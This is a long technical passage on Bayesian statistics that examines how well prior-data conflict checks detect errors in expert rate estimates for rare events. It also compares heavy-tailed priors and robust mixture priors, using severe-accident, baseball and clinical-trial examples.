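Even the one-sided check reveals little in the real record of small-break loss-of-coolant accidents. The prior mean of 0.00266 per reactor-year implies 5.6 events in 2,102 reactor-years, and none occurred. If the analyst had been certain of that mean, the probability of no events would have been 0.004, a clear conflict. It was 0.56 under the gamma prior and 0.25 under the lognormal prior. Evans and Moshonov's check gives 1 for both priors, because zero is the most probable count under each.

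The record of no events in 2,102 years did not conflict with either prior, because both already gave substantial probability to rates low enough to produce it. Data can still disagree with the prior mean and have a large effect when there is no conflict. This record cut the lognormal estimate to about an eighth of its original value.

Although the two priors have the same mean and variance, the p-value would reach 5% after about 10,700 reactor-years without a small break under the lognormal prior, but only after about five billion under the gamma prior. The record is also too weak to show which prior is better, because it is only a little over twice as probable under the gamma prior as under the lognormal.

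### What one event can show

A single event can reveal that a prior is too low. Under the severe-accident prior, the probability of at least one accident in ten years is 0.1%, so one accident would indicate a conflict at any commonly used threshold.

But the check can detect the error only if an accident happens. If the true rate were a hundred times the experts' mean, the probability of at least one accident in ten years would be only 9.5%, and the check would miss the error the other 90.5% of the time. The next table gives the probability of detection for other rates and longer records.

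| True rate (per year) | 10 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the experts' mean) | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The analyst needs about 160 years of observation for an 80% chance of detecting a hundredfold error, and about 4,300 years for a tenfold error. One reason for the steep increase is that a single accident stops being surprising after about 540 years, when the probability of at least one accident under the prior rises above 5%. From then on, the check needs two accidents to signal a conflict, and later three.

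The power depends on the expected number of events, which is the true rate multiplied by the exposure. Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2016), in *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, prove a related result about estimates of an event's probability per trial. If the prior density behaves like a power of that probability near zero, as it does for all beta priors, the posterior mean is very likely to be close to the truth once the expected number of events exceeds a constant. The constant depends on the prior and the accuracy required, but not on how rare the event is. With a uniform prior, for example, 16 expected events are enough for at least an even chance that the estimate is within 50% of the true probability.

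Fudenberg and colleagues also show that no weaker condition on the amount of data would be enough. The severe accident is far from meeting their condition, because even at a hundred times the experts' rate, the expected number of events in ten years is only 0.1.

A check on a single event also does not account for how confident the experts were. When the expected number of events is small, the p-value after one early event is approximately the prior mean rate multiplied by the exposure, whatever the shape of the prior. Two experts with the same prior mean can therefore both get a p-value of 0.1%, even if one claims to know the rate to within a factor of two and the other gives a range spanning a factor of a thousand. The p-value shows that the event was improbable under the prior, but not whether the expert had allowed for higher rates.

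### Checking a hundred rates at once

Risk assessments contain many rates, and checking each one adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose an assessment has 100 independent rates, each with the severe-accident prior and ten years of records. Even if every prior is right, the probability of at least one event is 9.5%, so about one such assessment in ten would contain a false alarm.

Presanis (2017) describes this multiple-testing problem in models that combine many data sets and are checked for conflict at many points. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of checks, so 5% becomes 0.05% for 100 checks.

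For rare events, this correction removes nearly all the test's power. One accident in ten years has a p-value of 0.1%, which no longer meets the threshold. The analyst would need two accidents to detect a conflict. Even if the true rate were a hundred times the experts' mean, the chance of two or more in ten years would be 0.5%.

The analyst would do better to keep the looser threshold and investigate each alarm. At least one accident in ten years is about 95 times as probable if the experts' rate is a hundred times too low as it is under their prior. If ten of the 100 rates were too low by that much, the analyst could expect about one true alarm and 0.09 false ones. If only one were, true and false alarms would be about equally likely. So how likely an alarm is to be true depends on how often experts make such errors, which the p-value does not measure.

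The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent. In a fault tree, several branches may use the same valve data, so a single bad prior could cause several checks to indicate a conflict. Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, point out that parameters shared between data sources can create conflicts among the data and with the model's structure. When checks in related parts of an assessment indicate conflicts, an analyst should therefore look for a possible common cause before revising each prior separately.

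### What the published studies measured

Statisticians have studied the power of conflict checks mostly on more plentiful data. In work on prior expansions, Nott and colleagues simulated counts in three categories that the prior treated as equally likely. They compared a check designed to detect a prior that was too concentrated with one designed to detect a prior centred in the wrong place. With 500 simulated data sets at each setting and a 5% threshold, each check had more power against the error it was designed to detect. This suggests that an analyst should decide which error matters most before choosing a check. The results can't be used to estimate a check's power when there is only one event, because none of the three categories was rare.

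The posterior predictive p-value compares the data with predictions from the posterior instead of the prior. *Small-Variance Priors Can Prevent Detecting Important Misspecifications in Bayesian Confirmatory Factor Analysis* reports simulations of models that explain test scores by a few hidden traits. A test based on this p-value rarely rejected an inappropriate model unless the priors were unrealistically restrictive and both the sample and the error in the model were quite large.

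The posterior predictive check is weaker than the prior predictive check because the data have already shaped the posterior. For the plant with 20 events in 50 years, the prior predictive probability of at least 20 events was 0.08%. The posterior predictive probability of at least 20 events in another 50 years is about 6%, so a posterior check with a 5% threshold would miss a conflict that the prior check detects easily.

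Low power isn't always a fault. Gelman compares two simple examples with normal data and argues that the posterior predictive check's low power is desirable in one and that the check seems inappropriate in the other. If a vague prior predicts accurately, there may be no reason to reject it. This defence doesn't apply to the severe accident, where a prior a hundred times too low would make the predictions for the next decade wrong by about the same factor.

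### What "no conflict found" means

Software can make a passed check sound more reassuring than it is. *Prior-Data Conflict Diagnostics* (Penn), the documentation for the bayprior package, recommends that users "proceed" when there is no conflict, because the prior is consistent with the data. This is reasonable for its example of adverse drug events, where the prior implies 15 events in 100 person-years. Zero events would have a probability of about 1 in 2,000 under that prior, so the check could easily have found a conflict.

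Ten years without the severe accident have a probability of 99.9% under the experts' prior and 90.5% if the rate is a hundred times higher. Penn warns in the paper on the package that conflict checks typically have too little power to justify accepting or rejecting a prior. Nott and colleagues, in their work on divergences, also stress that these p-values measure surprise, not evidence. A high p-value after a decade without an accident therefore gives hardly any support to the experts' figure.

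Evans, Guttman and Li (2017), in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference with a Dirichlet*, describe a calculation that can be made before any data are collected. The analyst states a hypothesis and picks an alternative that differs from it by enough to matter. The "bias in favour" of the hypothesis is the probability that the data will fail to count against it when the alternative is true. If this bias is large, data that favour the hypothesis should have little influence on the conclusion. Their example tests whether blood type is related to stomach disease in 8,766 people, and the bias in favour of no relationship was 0.12.

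For the severe accident, the hypothesis might be that the rate is at most 4 in 10,000 per year, the top of the experts' 90% range, and the alternative that it is 1 in 100 per year. A ten-year record with no accidents slightly raises the probability of the hypothesis, but such a record would occur 90.5% of the time under the alternative, so the bias is 0.905. Reducing it to 0.12 would take about 210 years of observation.

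Analysts who report no conflict should also report the smallest error that their check had a good chance of detecting. With ten years of data on the severe accident, the check has an 80% chance of signalling a conflict only if the true rate is at least about 0.16 per year, which is 1,600 times the experts' mean. With 100 years of data, the true rate would still have to be 160 times the mean.

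## When do heavy-tailed priors let surprising data win?

A conflict check warns the analyst but doesn't change the estimate. Suppose the experts put the rate of severe accidents at 1 in 10,000 per year, but five occur in ten years. Under the experts' gamma prior, the chance of five or more accidents in that time is less than one in 100 trillion, so any check would signal a conflict. Yet the posterior mean is only 5.5/5,010, or about 0.0011 per year, compared with an observed rate of 0.5 per year.

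An analyst can guard against this in advance by choosing a heavy-tailed prior, whose density falls slowly at extreme values. The theory of conflict resolution describes when such a prior loses influence and how much it loses.

### Why normal priors always compromise

If a normal prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a measurement of 10 has a standard error of 1, the posterior mean is 5, which is five standard deviations from both the prior mean and the measurement. If the measurement is 100, the posterior mean is 50. The posterior standard deviation is 0.71 in both cases, so the posterior looks more precise than either the prior or the measurement, no matter how far apart they are.

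A Cauchy distribution is a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom. If a Cauchy prior with the same quartiles replaces the normal prior, a measurement of 10 gives a posterior mean of about 9.8, and a measurement of 100 gives 99.98.

The slope of the log prior density near the data determines how strongly the prior pulls the estimate. For a normal prior, this slope grows in proportion to the distance from the prior's center. For a double exponential prior it is constant, and for a Cauchy prior it shrinks to about two divided by the distance.

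*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) compares the three priors on the batting averages of 18 baseball players. Roberto Clemente hit 0.400 in his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season, when the group average was 0.265. The predicted average for the rest of his season was 0.290 with the normal prior, 0.304 with the double exponential and 0.314 with the Cauchy. He hit 0.346. Across all 18 players, the Cauchy prior reduced the mean squared error by 5%. Even the Cauchy prediction was well below Clemente's result, because 45 attempts were too few to put his record far out in the prior's tail.

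### The conditions for giving up a source

De Finetti suggested using heavy tails to handle outliers in 1961, and Dawid published the first general conditions in 1973. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006) restate them for an outlying observation in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*. The same conditions apply to an outlying prior if the prior and the data swap roles. Let p(u) be the prior density at a distance u from the prior's centre, and L(v) the likelihood at a distance v from the data, measured towards the prior's centre.

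1. **The tail is locally flat.** For any fixed h, p(u + h)/p(u) → 1 as u → ∞.
2. **The tail does not rise again.** For some constants M and B, p(v) < M p(u) whenever v > u > B.
3. **The likelihood falls fast enough.** The integral ∫ k(v) L(v) dv is finite, where k(v) is the largest value of p(u − v)/p(u) over all u.

If all three conditions hold, the posterior approaches the normalised likelihood as the prior and the data move apart. A prior that is almost flat where the likelihood is concentrated cancels out of Bayes' theorem. The third condition ensures that the posterior probability near the prior's distant peak goes to zero. A standard normal prior fails the first condition because its ratio is exp(−uh − h²/2), which goes to zero as u grows when h is positive.

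The third condition is awkward to check, so in 1979 O'Hagan replaced it with requirements on the shape of the prior's tail. Beyond some point the density must fall steadily, and the slope of its logarithm must keep rising towards zero. Then k(v) is at most a constant divided by p(v), so the analyst only has to confirm that L(v)/p(v) has a finite integral, which means the likelihood must have a lighter tail than the prior.

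When two sources conflict, the one with the heavier tail loses its influence. O'Hagan later defined the credence of a density whose tail falls like u^(−c) as c. A Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom therefore has credence ν + 1, and Andrade and O'Hagan treat light-tailed distributions such as the normal as having infinite credence. The credences of observations that agree with one another add up, so several observations with moderate credence can override a prior that none of them could override alone. If two conflicting sources are both Cauchy distributions with the same scale, neither loses its influence. The posterior then has two peaks, each with about half the probability, and its mean lies between them, where there is almost no probability.

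The proofs cover fairly simple models. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review 50 years of results, from a single observation of one location parameter (a quantity that shifts the data up or down) to models with many location and scale parameters. They conclude that the results fall far short of the complexity of models in routine use. An analyst who puts heavy-tailed priors into a large fault tree therefore has no general theorem to rely on and has to test the whole model with made-up data that conflict with the priors. Progress since 2012 has been slow, partly because the proofs are what *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) calls highly technical and unintuitive.

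### A vaccine in Finland and Venezuela

Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009), in *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials*, applied the theory to two trials of a rotavirus vaccine. In Finland, 8 of 1,128 vaccinated children had severe gastroenteritis, compared with 92 of 1,145 given a placebo. Fúquene and colleagues used this result as the prior for a trial in Venezuela, where the figures were 70 of 1,112 with the vaccine and 135 of 1,095 with the placebo.

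The trials disagree strongly. On the log odds ratio scale, where negative values favour the vaccine, the Finnish result is −2.45 with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the Venezuelan result is −0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The gap is more than four times their combined standard deviation.

| Prior from Finland | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.49 |
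| Cauchy | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.63 |
| None (Venezuelan data alone) | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.65 |

The Venezuelan trial had about six times as much information as the prior, but the normal prior still moved the estimate noticeably. The normal prior also gave the narrowest interval of the three, as if the Finnish trial had confirmed the Venezuelan one. The Cauchy prior had almost no effect. That was better here, because the trial's researchers concluded that the two populations responded differently due to different levels of exposure to the virus.

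Both trials had plenty of events. For binomial data, Fúquene and colleagues prove that a Cauchy prior on the log-odds acts like a flat prior when the conflict is extreme, but the proof requires at least one success and at least one failure. Without a failure, the likelihood does not fall off as the failure probability approaches zero, so its tail on that side is not lighter than the prior's. The same is true for a Poisson rate when there are no events. Data with no events therefore cannot override a heavy-tailed prior, and records of severe accidents usually contain no events.

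### When the prior is too narrow

A prior can conflict with the data because its centre is far away or because the expert claimed too much precision. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, studies both cases for regression coefficients, using theory and simulations with 100 observations. The comparison covers a normal prior and three alternatives:

- **Student-t:** when the centre is wrong, its influence fades slowly and it leaves a trace in the posterior that increases the uncertainty of every coefficient. The trace is small when there are many observations.
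- **Log-Pareto tails:** this prior matches the normal exactly in the middle and has tails heavier than any Student-t. It drops out completely when the centre is wrong.
- **Constant tails:** this prior also matches the normal in the middle, but its density never falls below a fixed level.

Only the third prior, which has constant tails, deals with excessive precision. As the precision an expert claims increases, a Student-t prior concentrates at a single point, and so does the posterior. Constant tails prevent this, but they give the prior infinite total probability, so it works only when the data are informative enough to produce a proper posterior. It therefore cannot be used for an unbounded log-rate when the record contains no events, because such data do not exclude rates arbitrarily close to zero.

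Heavy tails therefore do not remove the need to widen an expert's range where there is reason to think it too narrow.

Gagnon recommends four degrees of freedom for Student-t priors, as a compromise between resembling the normal when the sources agree and losing influence when they conflict. Other work favours different tails. *Breakdown-Resistant Hierarchical Bayesian Calibration for Multi-Center Clinical Trials* (2026) compares priors for the differences between trial centres. Interval coverage was 30.6% with a normal prior, 91.7% with a Student-t with three degrees of freedom, and 97.2% with a double exponential. Most of the improvement came from replacing the normal, but the results also show that a prior with bounded influence (the double exponential) can do better than one whose influence disappears as the conflict grows (the Student-t).

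### Why rates are harder

A location parameter shifts the data, but a scale parameter, such as a standard deviation or an average waiting time, multiplies them. A power-law tail is nearly flat over a fixed distance, but it always falls by the same factor over a fixed ratio. Andrade and O'Hagan show that for scale parameters, the conflicting source is therefore only partly rejected. If the prior for such a parameter θ has a tail like θ^(−(ρ+1)), the posterior approaches the likelihood multiplied by θ^(−(ρ+1)), however extreme the conflict.

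Their example estimates a standard deviation from the observations 1, 2, 2 and 4 and one outlier. Here the data have the heavy-tailed distribution. Without the outlier, the estimate is 2.69. As the outlier grows, the estimate levels off at 4.76 instead of returning to 2.69. With normally distributed data, it would rise without limit.

For a Poisson rate, the prior's remaining influence can be expressed as a number of events. Suppose n events are observed over exposure t, and the prior's tail is like λ^(−(ρ+1)). Far from the prior's centre, the posterior is then proportional to λ^(n−ρ−1) e^(−tλ), which has a mean of (n − ρ)/t, so the prior in effect subtracts ρ events from the count. Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2019), in *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data*, prove this for a family of gamma mixtures as the count becomes large. A power-law prior has a finite mean only if ρ is greater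 than one, in which case it subtracts more than one event.

A heavy-tailed prior that in effect removes one or two events from the count hardly matters when there are hundreds. On a logarithmic scale the effect vanishes as the count grows, and *Inference on High-Dimensional Sparse Count Data* (2015) proves robustness for the log of a Poisson rate under priors of this kind. But when only one event is observed, a prior that removes more than one prevents the estimate from moving to the observed rate.

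### Five accidents in ten years

The same accounting explains what happens to the severe-accident estimate. Whatever the prior, the peak of the posterior for the log of the rate satisfies:

λt = n − pull(λ)

The pull, measured in events, is the downward slope of the log prior density of the log rate at that point.

| Type of prior | Pull, in events |
|---|---|
| Gamma with shape a and pseudo-exposure b | bλ − a |
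| Lognormal | ln(λ/median) / σ² |
| Power-law tail | ρ |
| Student-t on the log-rate, far from its centre | about (ν + 1) / ln(λ/median) |

The next table applies this to five accidents in ten years. The Student-t and Cauchy priors describe the log of the rate and have the same median and 90% range as the first lognormal.

| Prior | Pull at 0.5 per year (events) | Posterior mean (per year) |
|---|---|---|
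| Gamma (the experts' prior) | 2,500 | 0.0011 |
| Lognormal with the same mean and variance | 8.3 | 0.018 |
| Lognormal with the same 90% range | 2.4 | 0.28 |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Cauchy | 0.2 | 0.48 |

With the gamma prior, the data's weight in the estimate stays at 0.2% however many accidents occur, because the prior's pull on the estimate grows in proportion to the rate.

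The first lognormal does better, but at the observed rate its pull is equivalent to removing more events than the record contains. It has a heavier tail than the gamma, and *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) extends conflict resolution for location parameters to classes of distributions with tails of this intermediate kind. But five events determine a rate only to within a factor, so the prior's behaviour on the logarithmic scale is what matters. On that scale a lognormal is a normal distribution, and its pull keeps growing with distance from its centre, though slowly enough for a large count to overcome it. After 50 accidents in ten years, an observed rate of 5 per year, this lognormal would give an estimate of about 4 per year and the gamma prior 0.01.

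The second lognormal shows that width matters as well as tail shape. The first has an error factor of only 5.6, because a lognormal needs much less spread on the logarithmic scale than this gamma does to have the same variance. The second has an error factor of 31, which matches the experts' 90% range, and it raises the estimate fifteenfold, to more than half the observed rate. An analyst who reports only "a lognormal prior" leaves out this difference.

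A Student-t prior on the log-rate pulls the estimate less as the conflict between prior and data grows. The prior subtracts about half an event from the observed count, and the data almost entirely determine the estimate.

### Can experts state how heavy a tail should be?

A referee of the vaccine paper objected that researchers who have carefully built a prior would want it to affect the result, or would at least want to investigate its conflict with the data. Fúquene and colleagues replied that analysts can report results under several priors, and that nobody can tell whether their beliefs follow a normal distribution or a Student-t with six degrees of freedom. They argue that if experts cannot specify how heavy a prior's tails should be, analysts should choose the tails for robustness.

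People cannot judge a prior's degrees of freedom directly, and data are of little help. In the baseball example, two standard methods for comparing models slightly favored the normal prior, although the Cauchy predicted better. Robustness alone is also a poor guide for rare events, because the tail of the prior can determine the estimate even before an accident occurs.

Experts may find it easier to judge a prior by its consequences. An analyst could show them the posterior means in the table and ask which they would accept after five accidents, then ask the same about ten years without an accident. An expert who would abandon the original figure after five accidents does not believe the gamma prior, even if its 90% range looks right to them.

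### What the tail costs before any accident

Any Student-t prior on the log-rate gives the rate an infinite mean, because the prior's tail falls more slowly than the rate rises. Many decisions need only the probability of an accident in the first year, which is still finite. It is about 1 in 10,000 under the gamma prior, 3 in 10,000 under the Student-t with four degrees of freedom, and 1 in 100 under the Cauchy. These probabilities differ by up to a factor of about 100, even though all three priors could pass as statements of the same expert opinion.

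A defender of heavy tails can answer that accident-free years soon remove the excess. After ten years without an accident, the annual estimate falls to 1.4 in 10,000 under the Student-t prior and just under 3 in 10,000 under the Cauchy. The analyst can also cap the rate where physical evidence allows. A cap of one accident per year makes the mean finite and only slightly lowers the Student-t estimate after five accidents, from 0.45 to 0.43.

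This argument is convincing for the Student-t with four degrees of freedom, whose penalty is a factor of about three in the first year and much smaller after ten. Because a regulator usually has to decide before the ten quiet years have passed, the argument is weak for the Cauchy.

### Should a doubtful record win?

Surprising data can also be misleading. Thurman Munson, another of the 18 baseball players, hit 0.178 in his first 45 attempts and 0.316 for the rest of the season. The normal prior predicted 0.245 and the Cauchy prior 0.238, so the heavier tail made the prediction worse by giving more weight to an unlucky start. Gagnon's results also assume that the data can be trusted.

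A single reported accident may also be a misclassified event. With one reported accident in ten years, the Student-t prior gives a rate of 0.013 per year, more than 40 times the gamma estimate. But suppose false reports occur about once in 1,000 years. In ten years the analyst should expect 0.01 false reports, but only 0.001 real accidents if the experts are right. Even under the Student-t prior, a lone report is about seven times as likely to be false as real.

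The remedy is to include false reports in the likelihood and keep the heavy-tailed prior. The estimate after one report then falls from 0.013 to about 0.0018 per year. Giving the data a heavy-tailed distribution is a possible alternative, but *Robust Bayesian Modeling of Counts with Zero inflation and Outliers* (2021) proves that in its count models, with normal priors, even a power-law tail is not heavy enough for the model to reject an extreme count. An explicit false-report rate is also easier to check, because investigators can audit old reports.

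Five reports are much harder to dismiss, because at the same false-report rate, the chance of five independent false reports in ten years is less than one in a trillion. That figure would not apply if all five came from the same faulty sensor or the same misreading of the reporting rules, so an analyst should look for a shared cause before accepting a rate of 0.45 per year.

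## How can a prior allow for the experts being wrong?

With a heavy-tailed prior, the analyst has to express the chance of expert error through the shape of a tail, which hardly anyone can judge. A robust mixture prior expresses it as a probability. The analyst gives weight w to the experts' distribution and the remaining 1 − w to a vague distribution, which covers the case where the experts are wrong:

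prior(λ) = w × experts(λ) + (1 − w) × vague(λ)

*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) interprets the weight on the vague part of the prior as the probability that the earlier information is not relevant to the new case. Experts can debate whether that probability is 5% or 20%.

### How the data change the weights

The two parts work like rival hypotheses, so Bayes' theorem applies to them as well as to the rate. Let E(n) be the prior predictive probability of n events under the experts' distribution, and V(n) the same probability under the vague one. The chance that the experts' part applies and n events occur is w × E(n), and the chance that the vague part applies and n events occur is (1 − w) × V(n). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the new weight:

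new w = w E(n) / [w E(n) + (1 − w) V(n)]

Updating multiplies the odds on the vague part by V(n)/E(n). Each part is updated in the usual way, and the posterior mean is the average of the two updated means under the new weights. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the same formula for clinical trials and notes that a severe conflict drives the vague weight towards one.

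Suppose the experts still estimate the severe accident rate at 1 in 10,000 per year but are more confident than before. Their gamma prior has five pseudo-events in 50,000 pseudo-years and a 90% range from about 0.4 to 1.8 in 10,000. The analyst gives 5% of the weight to a vague gamma distribution with half a pseudo-event in 50 pseudo-years, whose mean is 1 in 100 per year.

| | Experts' part | Vague part | Mixture |
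|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the data | 95% | 5% | – |
| Mean before the data (per year) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| Probability of one accident in ten years | 0.0010 | 0.076 | 0.0048 |
| Weight after one accident | 20% | 80% | – |
| Mean after one accident | 0.00012 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Probability of no accident in ten years | 0.999 | 0.913 | 0.995 |
| Weight after no accident | 95.4% | 4.6% | – |
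| Mean after no accident | 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0005 |

One accident would raise the estimate by a fifth under the experts' prior alone, but it raises it more than thirtyfold under the mixture, because the accident was 76 times as probable under the vague part as under the experts' part. If the record is short compared with both pseudo-exposures, the probability of one event under each part is roughly the prior mean times the exposure, so the factor V(1)/E(1) is close to the ratio of the two means. That ratio is 100 here, and the factor is only 76 because ten years is not very short next to 50. A vague part with the same mean as the experts' would barely gain weight from an early accident, however wide it was.

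### From contamination models to clinical trials

The idea comes from contamination models in robust statistics, which assume that most observations follow the expected distribution and a small fraction ε come from another. Egidi and colleagues trace its use for priors to a 1986 paper by Berger and Berliner. In the Bayesian version, the elicited prior has weight 1 − ε, and the contaminating distribution can be any member of a large class. An analyst can then report the range of answers that the class allows.

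If 5% of the prior for the severe accident can be replaced by any contaminating distribution, the posterior mean after ten years without an accident can be anywhere from 0.95 to 20 in 10,000 per year. After one accident, it can be anywhere from 1.2 in 10,000 per year to about one accident every three years. A robust mixture prior gives a single answer because the analyst has picked one contaminating distribution.

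Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, made this practical for drug trials. They start from a meta-analytic-predictive prior, which predicts the response rate in a new trial from the rates in earlier ones and allows for differences between trials. This prior has no simple formula, so they approximate it with a mixture of two or three standard distributions. They then add a weakly informative component so that the prior loses influence faster when the new data disagree with it. Their example is an early-stage trial with historical controls from four studies, and they report that the designs had desirable properties both in repeated use and in the posterior results.

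In the secukinumab trial, the placebo prior was Beta(11, 32), with a mean of 26%, and one of the six placebo patients responded. If the statisticians had given 10% of the prior weight to a uniform distribution, this result would have lowered that weight to 4.5%. If five of the six had responded, it would have risen to 67%, and the estimated placebo rate would have been 61% instead of the 33% given by the Beta prior alone. Six patients are enough to test this prior because responses are common.

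### The choice of vague part

The next table varies the analyst's two choices and leaves the experts' distribution alone. All means are per 10,000 years.

| Vague weight | Vague mean (per year) | Mean before the data | After no accident in ten years | After one accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 109 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 200 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 21 | 16 | 238 |
| 5% | 0.001 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 11 |
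| 5% | 0.1 | 51 | 11 | 910 |

The estimate varies elevenfold after an accident-free decade and more than eightyfold after one accident. Before any data, the vague part of the prior adds its weight times its mean to the estimate, so a 5% chance of a rate near 1 in 100 adds as much as a 50% chance of a rate near 1 in 1,000.

Making the vague part as vague as possible does not avoid the choice. A distribution spread over an enormous range gives little probability to any particular result, so even a badly wrong informative prior can predict the data better, which statisticians call Lindley's paradox. In the accident example, suppose the vague part has half a pseudo-event in five minutes of pseudo-exposure, which implies about 50,000 accidents a year. Observing one accident in ten years would then lower the vague part's weight from 5% to 2.6%.

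Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, show that the paradox arises because analysts fix the weight first and then widen the vague part. They simulated a trial with 150 treated patients, 50 controls and a historical prior equivalent to 100 patients. When they fixed the weight and made the vague part's variance nearly infinite, the historical prior kept all the weight however strongly the data contradicted it. When they instead lowered the historical prior's starting weight from 50% to 11% as they widened the vague part, the results for modest conflicts hardly changed. Power was 80%, compared with 60% without historical data, and the false-positive rate peaked at about 17%. In an extreme conflict, the false-positive rate was 99% with the narrowest vague part and under 6% with the widest.

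The standard choice in trials is to centre the vague part on the informative prior's mean and give it as much information as one observation. This works badly for rare events. If one observation is one year, the vague part for the severe accident would have a pseudo-exposure of one year and a shape of 0.0001, which puts nearly all its probability on rates indistinguishable from zero. An accident would be even less probable under this distribution than under the experts' own, so observing one would cut the vague part's weight from 5% to 0.5%.

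Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, found that the standard vague part, a normal distribution centred on the historical mean, can also cause problems in trials. With 20 current patients and 15 historical ones, it pulled the estimate enough that the false-positive rate rose towards 100% as the conflict grew. Giving the vague part heavy tails, or centring it on the current data, capped the rate. Some mixtures also produced posteriors with two separate peaks, which they consider a sign of unresolved conflict. After one severe accident, the posterior is split in this way, with a fifth of its weight near 1 in 10,000 and the rest spread over much higher rates, so the mean of 0.020 describes neither part well.

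Software defaults need the same scrutiny. Penn adds a vague component with 20% weight to a prior for a response rate, giving a mixture with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.456. These figures imply that the vague component has a standard deviation of about 1, which is impossible for a quantity between zero and one.

For a rare event, the vague part should describe what the rate might be if the experts' reasoning failed. An analyst could base it on a wider class of systems, such as all chemical plants instead of plants with the same safety design. The vague part in the worked example gives only an 8% chance that the rate is below the experts' 1 in 10,000, so it assumes the experts are much more likely to have underestimated the rate than overestimated it. That assumption is defensible in safety work, but the analyst should state it.

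### The choice of weight

Setting the vague weight at 5% means assuming that about one such expert judgment in 20 does not apply. The natural way to check this is to compare earlier estimates by similar experts with what happened, but rare events seldom provide enough outcomes for that. In the nuclear case, the draft of WASH-1400 put the accident probability nearly 60 times higher than the experts polled in the 1950s had. But the later figure was also an estimate, and one case can't show how often such judgments fail.

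Records of more frequent failures, such as those of pumps and valves, could supply more cases if the analyst assumes that experts are no worse at judging rarer events. Even then the evidence would be weak, because if 20 past estimates all proved sound, the 95% upper limit on the error frequency would still be 14%. A weight of 14% on the vague component raises the severe accident's prior mean from 6 to 15 in 10,000.

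Ratta and colleagues suggest asking experts what observation would leave them evenly divided on whether the earlier information applies, instead of asking them for a weight. The analyst then solves for the weight that gives even odds after that observation. This suits continuous measurements, but accidents come in whole numbers, so the answers are coarse. An expert who would be evenly divided after one accident in ten years implies a vague weight of 1.3%. One who would need two accidents implies 0.006%, about 200 times smaller, and under that weight a single accident would raise the estimate only to 2.4 in 10,000. Asking about the time before the first accident would allow finer answers.

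Another option is to work backwards from the decision. Weru and colleagues describe a tipping-point analysis that Best and colleagues proposed for extending results from adults to adolescents. Analysts find the smallest weight on the adult data that still supports the conclusion, then judge whether that weight is reasonable. Suppose a regulator requires a mean below 1 in 1,000 per year. After ten quiet years, the severe-accident estimate meets this limit if the initial vague weight was below about 12%. The regulator then has to judge only whether the chance of the experts being wrong is below about 12%, which is easier than defending a specific value of 5%.

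An analyst who is unsure of the weight will get the same estimate of the rate by giving the weight a distribution as by fixing it at that distribution's average. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove this in *WAIC-Optimized Weight Gating for Mixture Priors in External Data Borrowing*. For example, a uniform distribution on the weight gives the same answer as a fixed weight of one half.

### Letting the data set the weight

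Several newer methods use the data to set the starting weight. *Bayesian dynamic borrowing in group-sequential design for medical device studies* describes the self-adapting mixture, in which the analyst picks the smallest difference between the current and historical rates that would make borrowing inappropriate, then tests whether the true difference is that large. The historical prior gets more weight when the data more strongly support agreement between the rates. The empirical robust mixture in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) uses the smallest vague weight at which the data no longer conflict with the whole prior. Egidi and colleagues base the weight on the distance between the real data and data simulated from the informative prior.

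Ten years without an accident is not enough data for these methods to distinguish agreement from conflict. Suppose a self-adapting mixture starts from even odds and compares the experts' rate with one ten times higher. The ten years leave the odds almost even, so the vague part gets about half the weight and the estimate is 40 in 10,000. The empirical robust mixture finds no conflict, gives the vague part no weight and returns the experts' 1 in 10,000. The two estimates use the same data but differ by a factor of 40 because of the methods' default settings.

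They can also borrow too much when data are plentiful. Zhou and colleagues construct a trial in which 46.6% of treated patients responded, compared with 43.5% of current controls and 40% of historical ones. The current data alone show no significant effect (p = 0.105). A fixed-weight mixture and two adaptive ones all lowered the control estimate enough to make the effect significant. Zhou and colleagues propose a preliminary check that allows borrowing only if the historical prior improves predictions of the current controls. In the worked example, if no accidents had been recorded, this check would always allow the experts' prior to be used instead of the vague one, because a record with no accidents is more probable at lower accident rates.

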